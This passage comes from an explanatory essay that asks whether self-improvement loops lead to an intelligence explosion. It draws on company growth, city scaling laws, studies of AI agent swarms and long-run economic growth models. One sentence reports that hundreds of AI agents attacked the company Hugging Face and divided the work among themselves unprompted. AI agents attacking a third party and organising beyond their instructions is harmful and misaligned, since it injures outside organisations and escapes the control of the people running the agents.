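The loop also has a limit. A well-fed child gains nothing from more food, and Pietschnig and Voracek suggest that such limits may explain why scores have risen more slowly in recent decades.

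The levelling-off of test scores gives sceptics an example of a feedback loop that improved people and then faded while the world kept getting richer. It is much weaker evidence that better minds do little for research, because most of the gains were probably in particular skills and nobody knows how much researchers gained. Proponents of an intelligence explosion can reply that schooling never changed the brain's design, so the century of rising scores did not test their claim. But then they cannot use those scores as evidence that better minds speed up discovery.

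## Companies and other organisations

An organisation can become more capable even if its members do not, by hiring more people, dividing the work better and buying better machines. Companies such as Intel and Google can do things that no single person could, and Naam argued in 2010 that they show self-improving superhuman intelligence is nothing new.

### Naam's argument

Designing a modern processor takes thousands of engineers and a vast number of computers, so at that task Intel is far more capable than any person. Its engineers design new chips on computers that contain its older ones, so Intel also uses its products to improve itself. Google's staff likewise use its search engine and programming tools to write its software. Yet neither company has improved at a runaway pace, and both have grown more slowly as they have got larger. Naam concluded that an intelligence greater than ours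 can improve itself without causing an explosion.

In 2014 he returned to the subject in guest posts on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog. One argued that the singularity, a point at which technological change outruns human understanding, was further away than many people assumed. SelfAwarePatterns' *Are we headed for a Singularity?* (2014) welcomed the posts and agreed that a sudden takeoff was unlikely in our lifetimes.

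Naam expected AI to behave like Intel because a mind twice as intelligent is probably more than twice as hard to create. If it is four times as hard, and a designer's speed is proportional to its intelligence, each doubling of intelligence takes twice as long as the one before and growth is linear. If it is exactly twice as hard, every doubling takes the same time, and if it is less than twice as hard, each doubling takes less time than the last. Intel's history fits Naam's assumption but doesn't establish it, because nobody has measured how hard it is to create a mind.

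The companies' accounts do show slower growth. The figures below are not adjusted for inflation.

| Company | Period | Revenue at start and end | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 1990–2000 | $3.9 billion to $33.7 billion | 24% |
| Intel | 2000–2010 | $33.7 billion to $43.6 billion | 3% |
| Intel | 2010–2020 | $43.6 billion to $77.9 billion | 6% |
| Google | 2004–2009 | $3.2 billion to $23.7 billion | 49% |
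| Google | 2009–2014 | $23.7 billion to $66 billion | 23% |
| Google | 2014–2019 | $66 billion to $162 billion | 20% |
| Google | 2019–2024 | $162 billion to $350 billion | 17% |

Revenue is a poor measure of capability, since it also depends on customers and rivals. Intel's revenue fell to about $53 billion by 2024, although its engineers knew more about chips than ever. A large company's growth can also speed up. Nvidia's revenue rose from $27 billion to $130 billion in the two years to January 2025, because AI companies suddenly wanted its chips.

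Two companies and a counterexample are weak evidence, but economists have studied company growth in much larger samples. In 1931 Robert Gibrat proposed that a company's percentage growth does not depend on its size. Later studies found that small companies grow faster if they survive. In 2013 John Haltiwanger, Ron Jarmin and Javier Miranda used records covering nearly all private employers in the United States to show that this is mostly because small companies tend to be young. Among companies of the same age, size made little consistent difference. So Naam is right that large companies don't usually accelerate, but they may slow down more because they have used up the opportunity that made them large than because of their size.

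### Collective superintelligence

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, summarises the three forms of superintelligence he distinguished. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but faster. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, much as people do things that other animals cannot. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better.

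A company resembles the last of these but falls far short of Bostrom's definition. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Collective superintelligence*, the system must vastly outperform "any current cognitive system" across many very general domains. No existing company can meet this standard, because existing companies are among the systems it would have to outperform. The standard also changes over time. Bostrom remarked that humanity today, with at least a thousand times as many people as in the Pleistocene, the epoch that ended about 12,000 years ago, might be approaching superintelligence by that epoch's standards.

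AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* says that companies are superintelligent only in a limited sense. They come closest to collective superintelligence and lack the speed and quality forms. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* argues that companies are superhuman at work that splits well among many people, but at other work perform no better than a very able person, and sometimes worse. A company can test a million parts far faster than any individual, but it can't match Einstein by hiring a thousand average physicists.

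Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes about AI, also rejects the comparison. His *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018) answers the fiction writer Ted Chiang, who had compared superintelligent AI with runaway capitalism. Alexander grants that companies, like evolution, pursue a goal relentlessly without being human, but, as his title suggests, he does not think this makes them a substitute for extremely smart computers. The dispute has continued, and thezvi's newsletter *AI #189* (autumn 2026) has a section headed "Corporations Are Not Superintelligences".

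Such objections weaken Naam's case against an explosion driven by a single mind of much higher quality than ours. They do much less to weaken his case against another common picture of the explosion, in which millions of copies of an AI researcher work in parallel. Those copies would form a collective, and companies are the best-documented collectives.

### How a company improves itself

A company can improve its methods, staff, software and equipment. These improvements raise profits, which pay for further improvements. If a company reinvests half its profit, and every dollar reinvested adds 20 cents to its yearly profit, then profit grows by 10% a year. For that rate to rise, the company would need to earn more on each new dollar as it grew, or reinvest a larger share of its profit. It cannot reinvest more than its whole profit, although lenders and shareholders can add more money for a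 time.

Several things lower the return. The most familiar is the effort of coordinating people. Six people form 15 pairs who may need to talk to each other, 12 people form 66, and 1,000 people form nearly half a million. Companies avoid most of these conversations by appointing managers. If each manager supervises ten people, 1,000 workers need only 111 managers. But a message between workers in different divisions may pass through five managers, any of whom can delay or distort it.

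Companies also lose knowledge. In 1990, Linda Argote and colleagues estimated that after a year without production, the shipyards that built Liberty ships, the American cargo ships of the Second World War, would retain only about 3% of what they had learned. Peter Thompson's later reanalysis found much slower forgetting, so the exact rate is uncertain.

Good methods spread slowly too. Chad Syverson found that, within narrowly defined American industries, factories near the top in productivity produced almost twice as much as those near the bottom from the same labour, equipment and materials. If copying were easy, the gap should be much smaller.

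An experiment in India shows why it is hard for companies to improve themselves. Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues gave months of free management advice to randomly chosen textile factories near Mumbai. They recommended ordinary practices, such as recording faults, maintaining machines on a schedule and tracking stock. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year. The owners had not adopted these practices before, largely because they had not heard of them or doubted that they would pay.

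When the researchers returned about nine years after the experiment, the factories had dropped roughly half of the practices. Managers had left, and directors had too little time. Many practices had spread to other factories in the same companies, but few had reached the other companies in the study.

Competitors weaken the loop in the opposite way, by copying too well. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2% of the total benefit of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Customers got most of the rest through lower prices. So a company can improve quickly and have little extra profit to reinvest, while the wider economy gains a great deal. A single company's growth is therefore a weak test of how strongly improvements feed back across an industry. Naam's example understates the loop for the same reason that Engelbart's laboratory did.

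### Cities gain with size and companies lose

A group of physicists and social scientists associated with the Santa Fe Institute asked what happens to output as organisations of different kinds get larger. Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues published their results for cities in 2007. They fitted data on cities to the equation

Y = Y₀ N^b

where N is the population, Y is something the city produces or uses, and the exponent b says how fast Y rises with N. If b is 1, doubling the population doubles Y. Economic output and wages had exponents of roughly 1.15, new patents 1.27 and road surface 0.83. When one American city is twice as large as another, then, each resident typically produces about 11% more and patents about 21% more, and needs about 11% less road.

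The researchers turned this into a model of growth. A city spends part of its output on maintaining its existing population and the rest on adding people:

dN/dt = (Y₀/E) N^b − (R/E) N

Here R is the amount of resources needed to maintain a person and E is the amount needed to add one. If b is below 1, maintenance eventually uses all the output and the city stops growing. If b is above 1 and the city is large enough to cover its maintenance, output exceeds maintenance by a growing margin. The growth exponent of a large city is then close to b. If b is 1.15, each doubling takes about 10% less time than the last, and the model's population becomes infinite after roughly ten times as long as the first doubling took.

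The model includes resets because no real city has grown to infinite size. Before the curve becomes vertical, the city runs out of some resource and would collapse unless an innovation, such as a new source of energy, changed Y₀, R or E and started a new curve. Each new curve starts with a larger city and takes less time to become vertical, so the innovations have to come faster and faster. The researchers pointed to New York, whose growth rate since 1790 seems to show several bursts of acceleration followed by slowdowns.

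The scaling data are stronger than the growth model. Real cities grow mainly through births and migration, so a city can gain people without using its own output to add them. Comparing large and small cities in a single year also can't show that a city will become more productive as it grows, because some cities may be large because they are productive. The statistician Cosma Shalizi reanalysed the American data in 2011 and found that a logarithm fitted output per person about as well as the power law. If the logarithm is right, the model no longer predicts the same runaway growth. The model is also hard to refute, because it allows a reset whenever growth slows.

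Companies scale in the opposite way to cities. In his 2017 book *Scale*, West reports exponents of around 0.9 for American companies, so a company with twice as many staff makes about 7% less per employee. In the growth model, an exponent below 1 means that maintenance eventually uses all the income and growth stops. West suggests that companies become more bureaucratic and less varied as they grow, whereas cities keep adding new kinds of business and nobody manages the whole. With Madeleine Daepp, Marcus Hamilton and Bettencourt, he found in 2015 that about half of publicly traded North American companies disappear within roughly ten years, most often because another company buys them.

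The contrast between cities and companies matters for AI because the same people can produce increasing or decreasing returns depending on how they are organised, so neither exponent is a property of human brains themselves. Proponents of an intelligence explosion who cite cities have to explain why a group of AI systems run by one laboratory should scale like a city rather than a company.

### Kasparov against the World

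Yudkowsky blamed much of this on how people communicate. In the reply that MIRI published, his example is Kasparov's 1999 win over the online crowd known as "the World". More than 50,000 people voted on the crowd's moves, with a day to choose each one, and Kasparov needed four months and 62 moves to win. Yudkowsky concluded that one brain had beaten thousands of times as much brain matter, presumably because human speech connects brains slowly.

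Kasparov won, but he said that he had never put so much effort into a game. He would have beaten the average voter almost without thinking, so the group played far above the level of its typical member. That fits AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* (2016), which finds that groups often outperform individuals of similar average intelligence.

The rules also wasted much of what the group knew. A vote counted the same whether the voter had studied the position for ten hours or ten seconds, and the voters argued on a public forum, so Kasparov could read their plans. A hierarchy in which the strongest players decided would probably have done better. Yudkowsky is right that adding people is an inefficient way to add ability, but voting is only one way to combine people, and we can't tell from this game how much of the inefficiency came from voting and how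 much from relying on speech.

### Do groups of AI agents escape these costs?

AI agents should avoid some of the problems that hold companies back. They do not retire, and a company can copy an agent along with everything it knows. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, an online essay, argues that copies of one model should collaborate better than people, since any further training can apply to all of them and each can understand what the others write. A commenter objected that nobody knows how to merge a million copies that have each learned a different skill into one model that has all the skills.

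In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect the next explosion to be social, rejecting the usual picture of a single huge mind. They expect agents to split into copies, divide work and recombine the results. Experiments so far give this idea mixed support.

The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds* describes 180 experiments with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers varied how the agents worked together and kept the instructions, tools and amount of computing the same. On financial analysis, where separate agents can examine sales, costs and market data, a team with a central coordinator did 81% better than one agent. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39 to 70% worse than one agent, because each step changes what is possible in the next. Adding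 agents rarely helped when one agent could already solve more than about 45% of a task.

Researchers at NTT Research and Harvard got a result closer to the World's troubles against Kasparov. In their test, each agent sees part of a national flag, and the group has to agree on the country. Groups of 16 did best, according to Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, a Croatian report. Smaller groups gathered too little evidence, while larger ones split into camps whose members confirmed each other's guesses. Teams that mixed different models also did better than teams of one model, according to destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?*, so being identical isn't purely an advantage.

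Newer models may be better at organising themselves. Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, thought people would have to design teams of agents as carefully as they design companies, but in One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm* he writes that he was wrong and that AI can learn to organise work too. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, with tools for sending messages. When hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, they formed teams and divided the work without being told to.

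Better organisation has not removed diminishing returns. According to Understanding AI, Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 found that performance improved most between one agent and ten, and much less after that. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had longer, so the extra agents mostly saved time.

Ord estimates that λ, which measures how much adding researchers speeds up research, is between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, similar to economists' estimates for human teams. At 0.6, a hundred agents finish a task about 16 times as fast as one agent but use about six times as much computing in total.

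In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved a famous mathematical problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The agents ran for 88 hours, equivalent to about a century of work by one agent. But OpenAI's Noam Brown said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well. He gave most of the credit to the underlying model and less than 10% to the use of many agents. OpenAI has not run the smaller experiment because even that would be so expensive.

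In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam returns to his argument of sixteen years earlier, now using such results as evidence. He accepts that adding agents speeds up work but finds that it does far less to improve their ability to solve harder problems. In the clearest experiments, he writes, each tenfold increase in agents brings a small gain, no larger than the last and often smaller. Millions of copies of today's models would then have difficulty making repeated breakthroughs, which he thinks a self-sustaining loop would probably need. He admits that he has less data than he would like.

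Naam contrasts this with the models that predict an explosion. In one model, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson assume that doubling the number of researchers doubles their output. Alan Chan and colleagues assume that doubling effective research labour speeds up software progress about 2.6 times. The next table shows how much these assumptions matter. Its last column assumes that agents do all the research, that doubling software quality lets a company run twice as many agents on the same computers, and that β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, is 0.6. The growth exponent is then λ + 1 − β.

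| Source of λ | λ | Speed-up from ten times as many agents | Growth exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, assumed | 1.38 | 24 times | 1.78 |
| Eth and Davidson, assumed | 1 | 10 times | 1.4 |
| Ord, upper estimate | 0.7 | 5 times | 1.1 |
| Ord, lower estimate | 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.9 |

With this illustrative β, the loop runs away at the top of Ord's range and slows down at the bottom. If Naam is right that the returns are even weaker, it slows down more sharply.

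Naam's measure may be too strict for research. A swarm that runs experiments faster can bring forward the next model, whose agents will be more intelligent, even though the swarm's own members don't become more intelligent. Researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, found that teams beat single agents on some long tasks even when the single agents had plenty of time, and that only the team finished one of the tasks. Teams helped most where they could check progress along the way, as AI researchers often can. Noah Smith, who republished Naam's post, doubts that the limits of swarms matter much while the models keep improving.

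Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* suggests a different limit, the means of dividing and coordinating research. It treats these as a separate input, so useful effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of combining their work. A robot factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers join the team, because they have to find changes, then make them, then test them. A good simulator would let them test many changes at once. On this account, adding agents achieves little beyond a certain point unless somebody also improves the tools for dividing the work, though the agents could do that themselves.

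For now, people are often the bottleneck. *マルチエージェントは「チーム」になれるのか* (及川 [Takuya Oikawa], 2026), a column for Japanese software developers, cites a survey of more than 10,000 developers by the analytics company Faros AI. Teams that used AI heavily completed 98% more code changes, but their time spent reviewing those changes rose by 91%.

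## Economic growth over the long run

Companies are parts of a larger self-improving system, the world economy. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI and later led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, thinks that system has been an intelligence explosion all along. In an October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether a million copies of Karpathy working in parallel would set off an explosion. He said yes, but that it would be "business as usual", because people have been automating their work for hundreds of years.

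If he is right, the sceptics' premise that no self-improvement loop has ever exploded needs rewording, because the largest one did, though the people living through it barely noticed.

### Karpathy's 2%

Karpathy says he looked for the effect of computers and mobile phones on GDP, the total output of an economy, and could not find it. New products spread so slowly that their effects average out to the same growth of about 2% a year. He counts compilers, code editors and search engines as earlier steps in a long process of automation, and expects AI to be the next step, with growth still at about 2%.

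The figure roughly fits the United States, where output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, according to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020). Productivity growth did speed up from 1995 to 2004, when American output per hour rose by about 3% a year, roughly twice as fast as in the decades before and after. Many economists credit information technology with much of the difference, but the gain was small and it faded, which is close to what Karpathy claims.

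Karpathy describes the same growth curve as both steady and explosive, and the second description is harder to understand. An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles every 35 years, and the doubling time never gets shorter. He may call it explosive because any exponential curve on an ordinary graph looks almost flat in the past and almost vertical at the present, whatever the date.

Patel objected that the longer record is not steady. Growth went from practically nothing to about 0.02% a year around 10,000 years ago, and then to 2%, so the steady part covers only the last two or three centuries. He also argued that a true artificial general intelligence would differ from earlier inventions because it would be labour itself, as if the world had gained ten billion people. Karpathy answered that computers were labour too, since they took over jobs that people used to do. He thought Patel was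 assuming a sudden jump with no historical precedent. Patel named the Industrial Revolution as a precedent, and Karpathy replied that he was suspicious of the records from before it.

Patel's other example was Hong Kong and Shenzhen, which grew by 10% or more a year for decades when they had many capable people and little capital. This shows that a society can build and reorganise at that speed. But both cities largely adopted machines and methods that other countries had already invented, whereas AI workers in the richest economies would soon need new inventions to keep growth that fast.

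In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Karpathy has to choose between an accelerating explosion and a fixed 2% growth rate, because the two are incompatible. He quotes an exchange in which one commentator said that people had achieved exponential growth with a constant level of intelligence, and another corrected him, saying the growth had been faster than exponential. Mowshowitz also points to the shrinking gaps between major events, from billions of years before multicellular life to a few hundred years between the industrial revolution and the information age. These gaps are weak evidence, since people choose which events to count and remember recent ones in more detail. Population and output figures are a better test.

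### More people, more ideas

The best-known explanation of the long acceleration comes from the economist Michael Kremer, who combined two old ideas in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993).

- More people have more ideas. Once somebody has invented the plough, any number of farmers can use the design without using it up. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions, and everyone benefits from all of them.
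- More ideas feed more people. Kremer assumed, as Thomas Malthus had, that population grows until income falls back to a level at which families only just replace themselves. Better farming then leads to more people and leaves each of them about as poor as before.

Together these make the growth rate of the population proportional to its size:

dN/dt = cN²

Here N is the number of people and c is a constant. The growth exponent is 2, so each doubling takes half as long as the last, and the curve is hyperbolic.

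Kremer compared this prediction with estimates of world population going back a million years. The table groups his figures into longer periods. The last row uses a current estimate of about 8.3 billion people.

| Period | Population at start and end | Growth per year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 4 to 5 million | 0.004% | 15,500 years |
| 5000–1000 BC | 5 to 50 million | 0.06% | 1,200 years |
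| 1000–200 BC | 50 to 150 million | 0.14% | 500 years |
| 200 BC–AD 1500 | 150 to 425 million | 0.06% | 1,100 years |
| 1500–1750 | 425 to 720 million | 0.21% | 330 years |
| 1750–1900 | 720 million to 1.6 billion | 0.54% | 130 years |
| 1900–1950 | 1.6 to 2.5 billion | 0.87% | 80 years |
| 1950–1990 | 2.5 to 5.3 billion | 1.9% | 37 years |
| 1990–2026 | 5.3 to 8.3 billion | 1.2% | 56 years |

Across 37 periods, Kremer found that each additional billion people was associated with growth about half a percentage point a year faster. Population size accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates, or 62% when he gave long periods more weight than short ones.

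Acceleration alone doesn't show that population caused it, so Kremer looked for regions that could not share ideas with each other. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut the Old World off from the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If larger populations invent more, the largest region should have been the most advanced when Europeans renewed contact around 1500.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² |
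|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.03 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.02–0.07 |

The Old World led in technology, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars, then Australia, and Tasmania last. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. Kremer notes that if technology were unrelated to population, the chance of this exact order would be 1 in 24.

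Four regions are a small sample, and they differed in climate and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate. The model also predicts the regions' order better than the sizes of the gaps between them. To reach the Old World's density by 1500, it needs a feedback about six times as strong as the one Kremer measured in the world figures, and even then it predicts only about a sixth of the actual density of the Americas. The test supports the claim that small, isolated groups fall behind, but it is much weaker evidence about how fast a large group accelerates.

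### Growth modes

Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky over UberTool, read much the same record as a series of jumps, in which the economy grows exponentially for a long time and then switches to a much faster exponential. He first summarised the idea in June 1998 in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, where he put the economy's doubling time at 15 years and suggested that a new growth mode might arrive within about 50 years, with a doubling time of between one month and four years.

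*Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* fits two million years of world output with three exponential growth modes, which Hanson calls hunting, farming and industry. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each mode, and each later mode grew at least a hundred times faster than the one before. His best-known estimates of the doubling times are about 224,000 years for hunting, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry. If the next jump were as large as the last, output would double roughly every 16 days. Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" that a mode in which output doubles in days might appear within a century.

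The caution is justified, because the forecast extrapolates from only two jumps and depends heavily on the doubling time used for industry. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of about 11% a year, which the world as a whole has never come near. Hanson's model treats the industrial mode as still taking over from farming, so it projects that growth will keep rising towards that rate. With his earlier figure of 15 years, the same calculation gives a doubling time of about three months for the next mode.

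### One curve to infinity

David Roodman, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), tried to fit a single equation to the whole record in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He used estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BC to 2019. He adapted a type of equation that financial economists use for prices, in which random shocks keep pushing the path up or down, so a plague or a lucky invention can delay or hasten everything that follows.

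In the best fit, the growth rate rises with output to the power of 0.55. This gives a growth exponent of 1.55, so each doubling takes about a third less time than the last. Starting from 2019, the fitted equation gives a 1 in 10⁶⁹ chance that output never becomes infinite, although Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. The median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

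He does not believe output will become infinite, but he takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. He thinks output could rise enormously, perhaps because of AI, or collapse if growth destroys something it depends on. The 16-year range covers only uncertainty within the equation, not the chance that the equation itself is wrong.

Roodman also tested how well the equation would have predicted each observation from the earlier ones. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulated paths, while all four observations since 1990 were low. Growth was therefore more abrupt in the nineteenth century than the equation predicts, and has been slower recently. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. If each later doubling took a third less time than the one before, output would become infinite in about 2060.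 But output has grown by about 3% a year since 2019, and at that rate the current doubling will take longer than the last.

An older forecast of this kind has already failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population over about 2,000 years, and predicted that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The date was partly a joke, but the curve stayed close to the real population for a time. It gives about 5.0 billion people for 1990, when there were 5.3 billion. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the real population began to fall below the curve in about 1993. For 2020 the formula gives nearly 27 billion, but the real figure was 7.8 billion.

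### How much the old figures can bear

Karpathy's suspicion of the early records is reasonable. Most of the early population figures come from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Censuses survive from Rome and China, but estimates for earlier periods are based on archaeology, and one published figure for about 5000 BC is eight times as high as the others.

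The studies also share their data. Hanson (2000) relied on a series by the economist Brad De Long, who used Kremer's population sources and calculated much of the missing output from population growth. Roodman's output figure for 10,000 BC is 4 million people multiplied by $400 each, a standard allowance for bare subsistence. The output figures for most of history are therefore derived from population estimates, so the agreement among the three studies is much closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

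Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance at Oxford, made the most thorough objection in a 2020 essay, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* He found little evidence that the growth rate rose steadily with the size of the economy before modern times. The early data are too unreliable to show it, and a few separate accelerations, mainly those that came with farming and industry, explain the record at least as well as one smooth curve.

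Kremer's own estimates do not show population growth accelerating smoothly. World population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 200 BC, but at less than half that rate over the next 1,700 years, even though there were more people to have ideas. Kremer can attribute the slowdown to the Black Death, the Mongol invasions and other disasters. But if such shocks can hide the trend for seventeen centuries, most of the evidence for a smooth curve must come from the few centuries after 1500.

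The two readings predict different effects from AI. If size alone drives growth, any large addition of workers should speed it up. If farming and industry each had causes of their own, such as coal or experimental science, AI will speed up growth only if it is a cause of the same kind. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* leaves both readings open, and points out that separate growth modes would raise the question of whether another is coming. Neither reading makes 2% a natural limit, as it is only the latest and fastest rate in the record, and no earlier rate lasted.

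### Why the loop broke

Economic growth has stopped accelerating, for now. Angus Maddison, whose estimates of past output most economists use, estimated that world output grew 0.9% a year from 1820 to 1870, 2.1% from 1870 to 1913, 4.9% from 1950 to 1973 and 3.2% over the next thirty years. Growth in the richest countries has held steady or slowed since the mid-twentieth century.

The most likely reason is that people stopped turning extra output into extra children. As countries get richer, death rates fall, then birth rates fall and population growth slows, a pattern demographers call the demographic transition. Economists have several explanations for the fall in births. When wages rise, parents give up more income to spend time on children, women have better-paid work available, and parents choose to educate a few children well. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and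 has since halved. The United Nations expects the population to peak near 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then fall slightly, according to Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026).

Kremer built this ending into the fuller version of his model. Ideas can arrive faster and faster, but population growth is limited because children take about twenty years to grow up. Once technology grows faster than the population, income per person starts to rise. Once income passes a certain level, families have fewer children, and higher output no longer leads to a larger population. This is the human counterpart of the limit on generation time that Ord describes for AI research. In the human case, the limit both capped the speed of the feedback loop and led to the conditions that broke it.

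Suppose land accounts for a third of production, so each extra person on the same land adds less than the one before. Doubling technology then supports eight times as many people at the same income. If the number of researchers grows in proportion to population, L is proportional to A³, and the growth exponent in the idea production equation becomes 1 − β + 3λ, compared with 1 − β for a fixed population.

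| Values | λ | β | Exponent while population follows technology | Exponent with fixed population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kremer's suggestion | 1.2 | 0.6 | 4 | 0.4 |
| An intermediate case | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Bloom and colleagues (2020), US economy | 1 | 3.1 | 0.9 | −2.1 |

In the first two rows, growth switches from much faster than exponential to slower than exponential, although researchers are just as productive as before. These exponents are for technology, so Kremer's 4 describes the same curve as his 2 for population. The last row uses the β from the journal version of Bloom and colleagues' study, slightly below the 3.4 in their 2017 draft. Growth in that row never accelerates, which seems to contradict the historical record, but this result depends on land's share of production. If land accounts for only a tenth, a value Kremer considers when he adds capital to the model,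 the exponent in the last row rises from 0.9 to 7.9. Growth can therefore speed up even if ideas get harder to find throughout history, provided that better technology keeps increasing the population enough.

The break was not complete, because rich countries kept adding researchers. US research effort has grown many times over since the 1930s, while the population has less than tripled. Governments and companies hired more people to do research, and schools trained more who could. This probably helped keep growth steady, but it can't continue indefinitely, because the number of researchers can't exceed the population. Roodman adds that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s with hardly any effect on economic growth per person, and that economists have no simple theory of why growth per person stayed so constant.

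Karpathy's forecast of continued 2% growth is therefore bolder than it sounds. Growth in the richest countries should slow this century, as fewer new researchers are added and ideas become harder to find. For growth to stay at 2%, something has to make up the shortfall, and AI may do so. AI's effect would then be large, even though GDP would only stay on its existing trend.

### Nordhaus's tests

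In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015 and published in 2021, William Nordhaus asked whether growth in the United States, the richest economy, shows any sign of accelerating again. He worked out what the country's statistics should look like if computing were about to dominate economic growth.

One group of tests concerns what people buy. Suppose productivity rises by 10% a year in computing and 1% everywhere else, and computing makes up 10% of spending. Average growth is then 1.9%. If computing's share rises to half, the average rises to 5.5%. If computing gets so cheap that its share falls to 5%, the average drops to about 1.5%, even though computing productivity still rises by 10% a year. Nordhaus found no sign that spending was shifting towards fast-improving products strongly enough to cause an acceleration.

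The other group of tests concerns how companies produce things. If computers can easily replace workers, then as computers get cheaper, companies should use ever more capital for each unit of output. The owners of capital should receive a growing share of income, information technology should make up more of the capital stock, and productivity should grow ever faster. Most of these tests failed. Productivity growth was not rising. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital had both gone up, but so slowly that Nordhaus put any such singularity about a century or more away.

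His method is more useful to both sides than fitting another curve to ancient population estimates, because it gives them signs to watch for and uses data that statisticians actually collected. Its weakness is that the data predate today's language models, and an acceleration that began inside AI laboratories would affect research first and the national accounts some years later.

### Two readings of the same history

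Sceptics have good reasons to cite this history. The Industrial Revolution was the fastest change in the record, and it still took generations. Kremer estimates that growth in income per person rose from 0.5% a year at the start of the nineteenth century to 2% by its end. Patel himself says that someone who looked closely at 1770 or 1870 would not have found a key invention behind the Industrial Revolution. The growth rate in the leading economies later levelled off, although more people than ever were working on new technology. If the most powerful known self-improvement loop took a century to quadruple the growth rate and then stopped raising it, it is reasonable to doubt that the next one will run away in a few years.

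Proponents can reply that growth was slow because it depended on people. A new generation of inventors took twenty years or more to raise, and farms had to feed them first. If Kremer is right, growth accelerated for as long as extra output led to more people, and stopped accelerating when families chose not to have more children as output rose. AI could restore the link between output and the number of minds. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* argues that if machines can replace workers very effectively, standard growth models typically predict explosive growth, because output can be invested in machines that produce more output. A company that earns more from its AI can buy more chips and run more copies, and a falling birth rate will not interrupt this process.

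Unlike the bare claim that loops don't explode, the proponents' reading explains both the acceleration and the levelling-off. But it relies on the weakest data and on a model in which each additional person is equally likely to have a new idea. That assumption is plausible for farmers who each try something slightly different in their own fields, but copies of one AI model are much more alike. Kremer's data include no population that grew by copying a single member.

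## Taking people out of the loop

If an AI company finds an algorithm that runs its AI researchers with half the computing, it can run twice as many on the same machines that day. The number of human researchers can't grow that fast, because children have to grow up first. Proponents of an intelligence explosion think this is why lathes, chips and the science of the last two centuries are poor guides to whether one will happen. Better tools made human researchers more productive, but did not create more of them.

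### Researchers made of software and chips

The idea production equation, dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β), takes L, the amount of research labour, as given from outside. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* sets out what changes when AI systems do all the research. The amount of labour is then

L = C × A

where C is the computing power devoted to research and A is the efficiency of the AI software, meaning how much research work it gets out of each unit of computing. Putting this into the equation gives

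dA/dt = δ (C × A)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The growth exponent was 1 − β with a fixed number of human researchers, and it is 1 + λ − β with AI researchers running on a fixed stock of computers. The new exponent is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β, or equivalently, whenever the returns to research, r, are above 1.

Suppose two technologies have each improved by 6% a year for a century, so their graphs of improvement look the same. In one, λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, and the research staff grew by 4% a year. In the other, λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6, and the staff had to grow by 9% a year for the same improvement.

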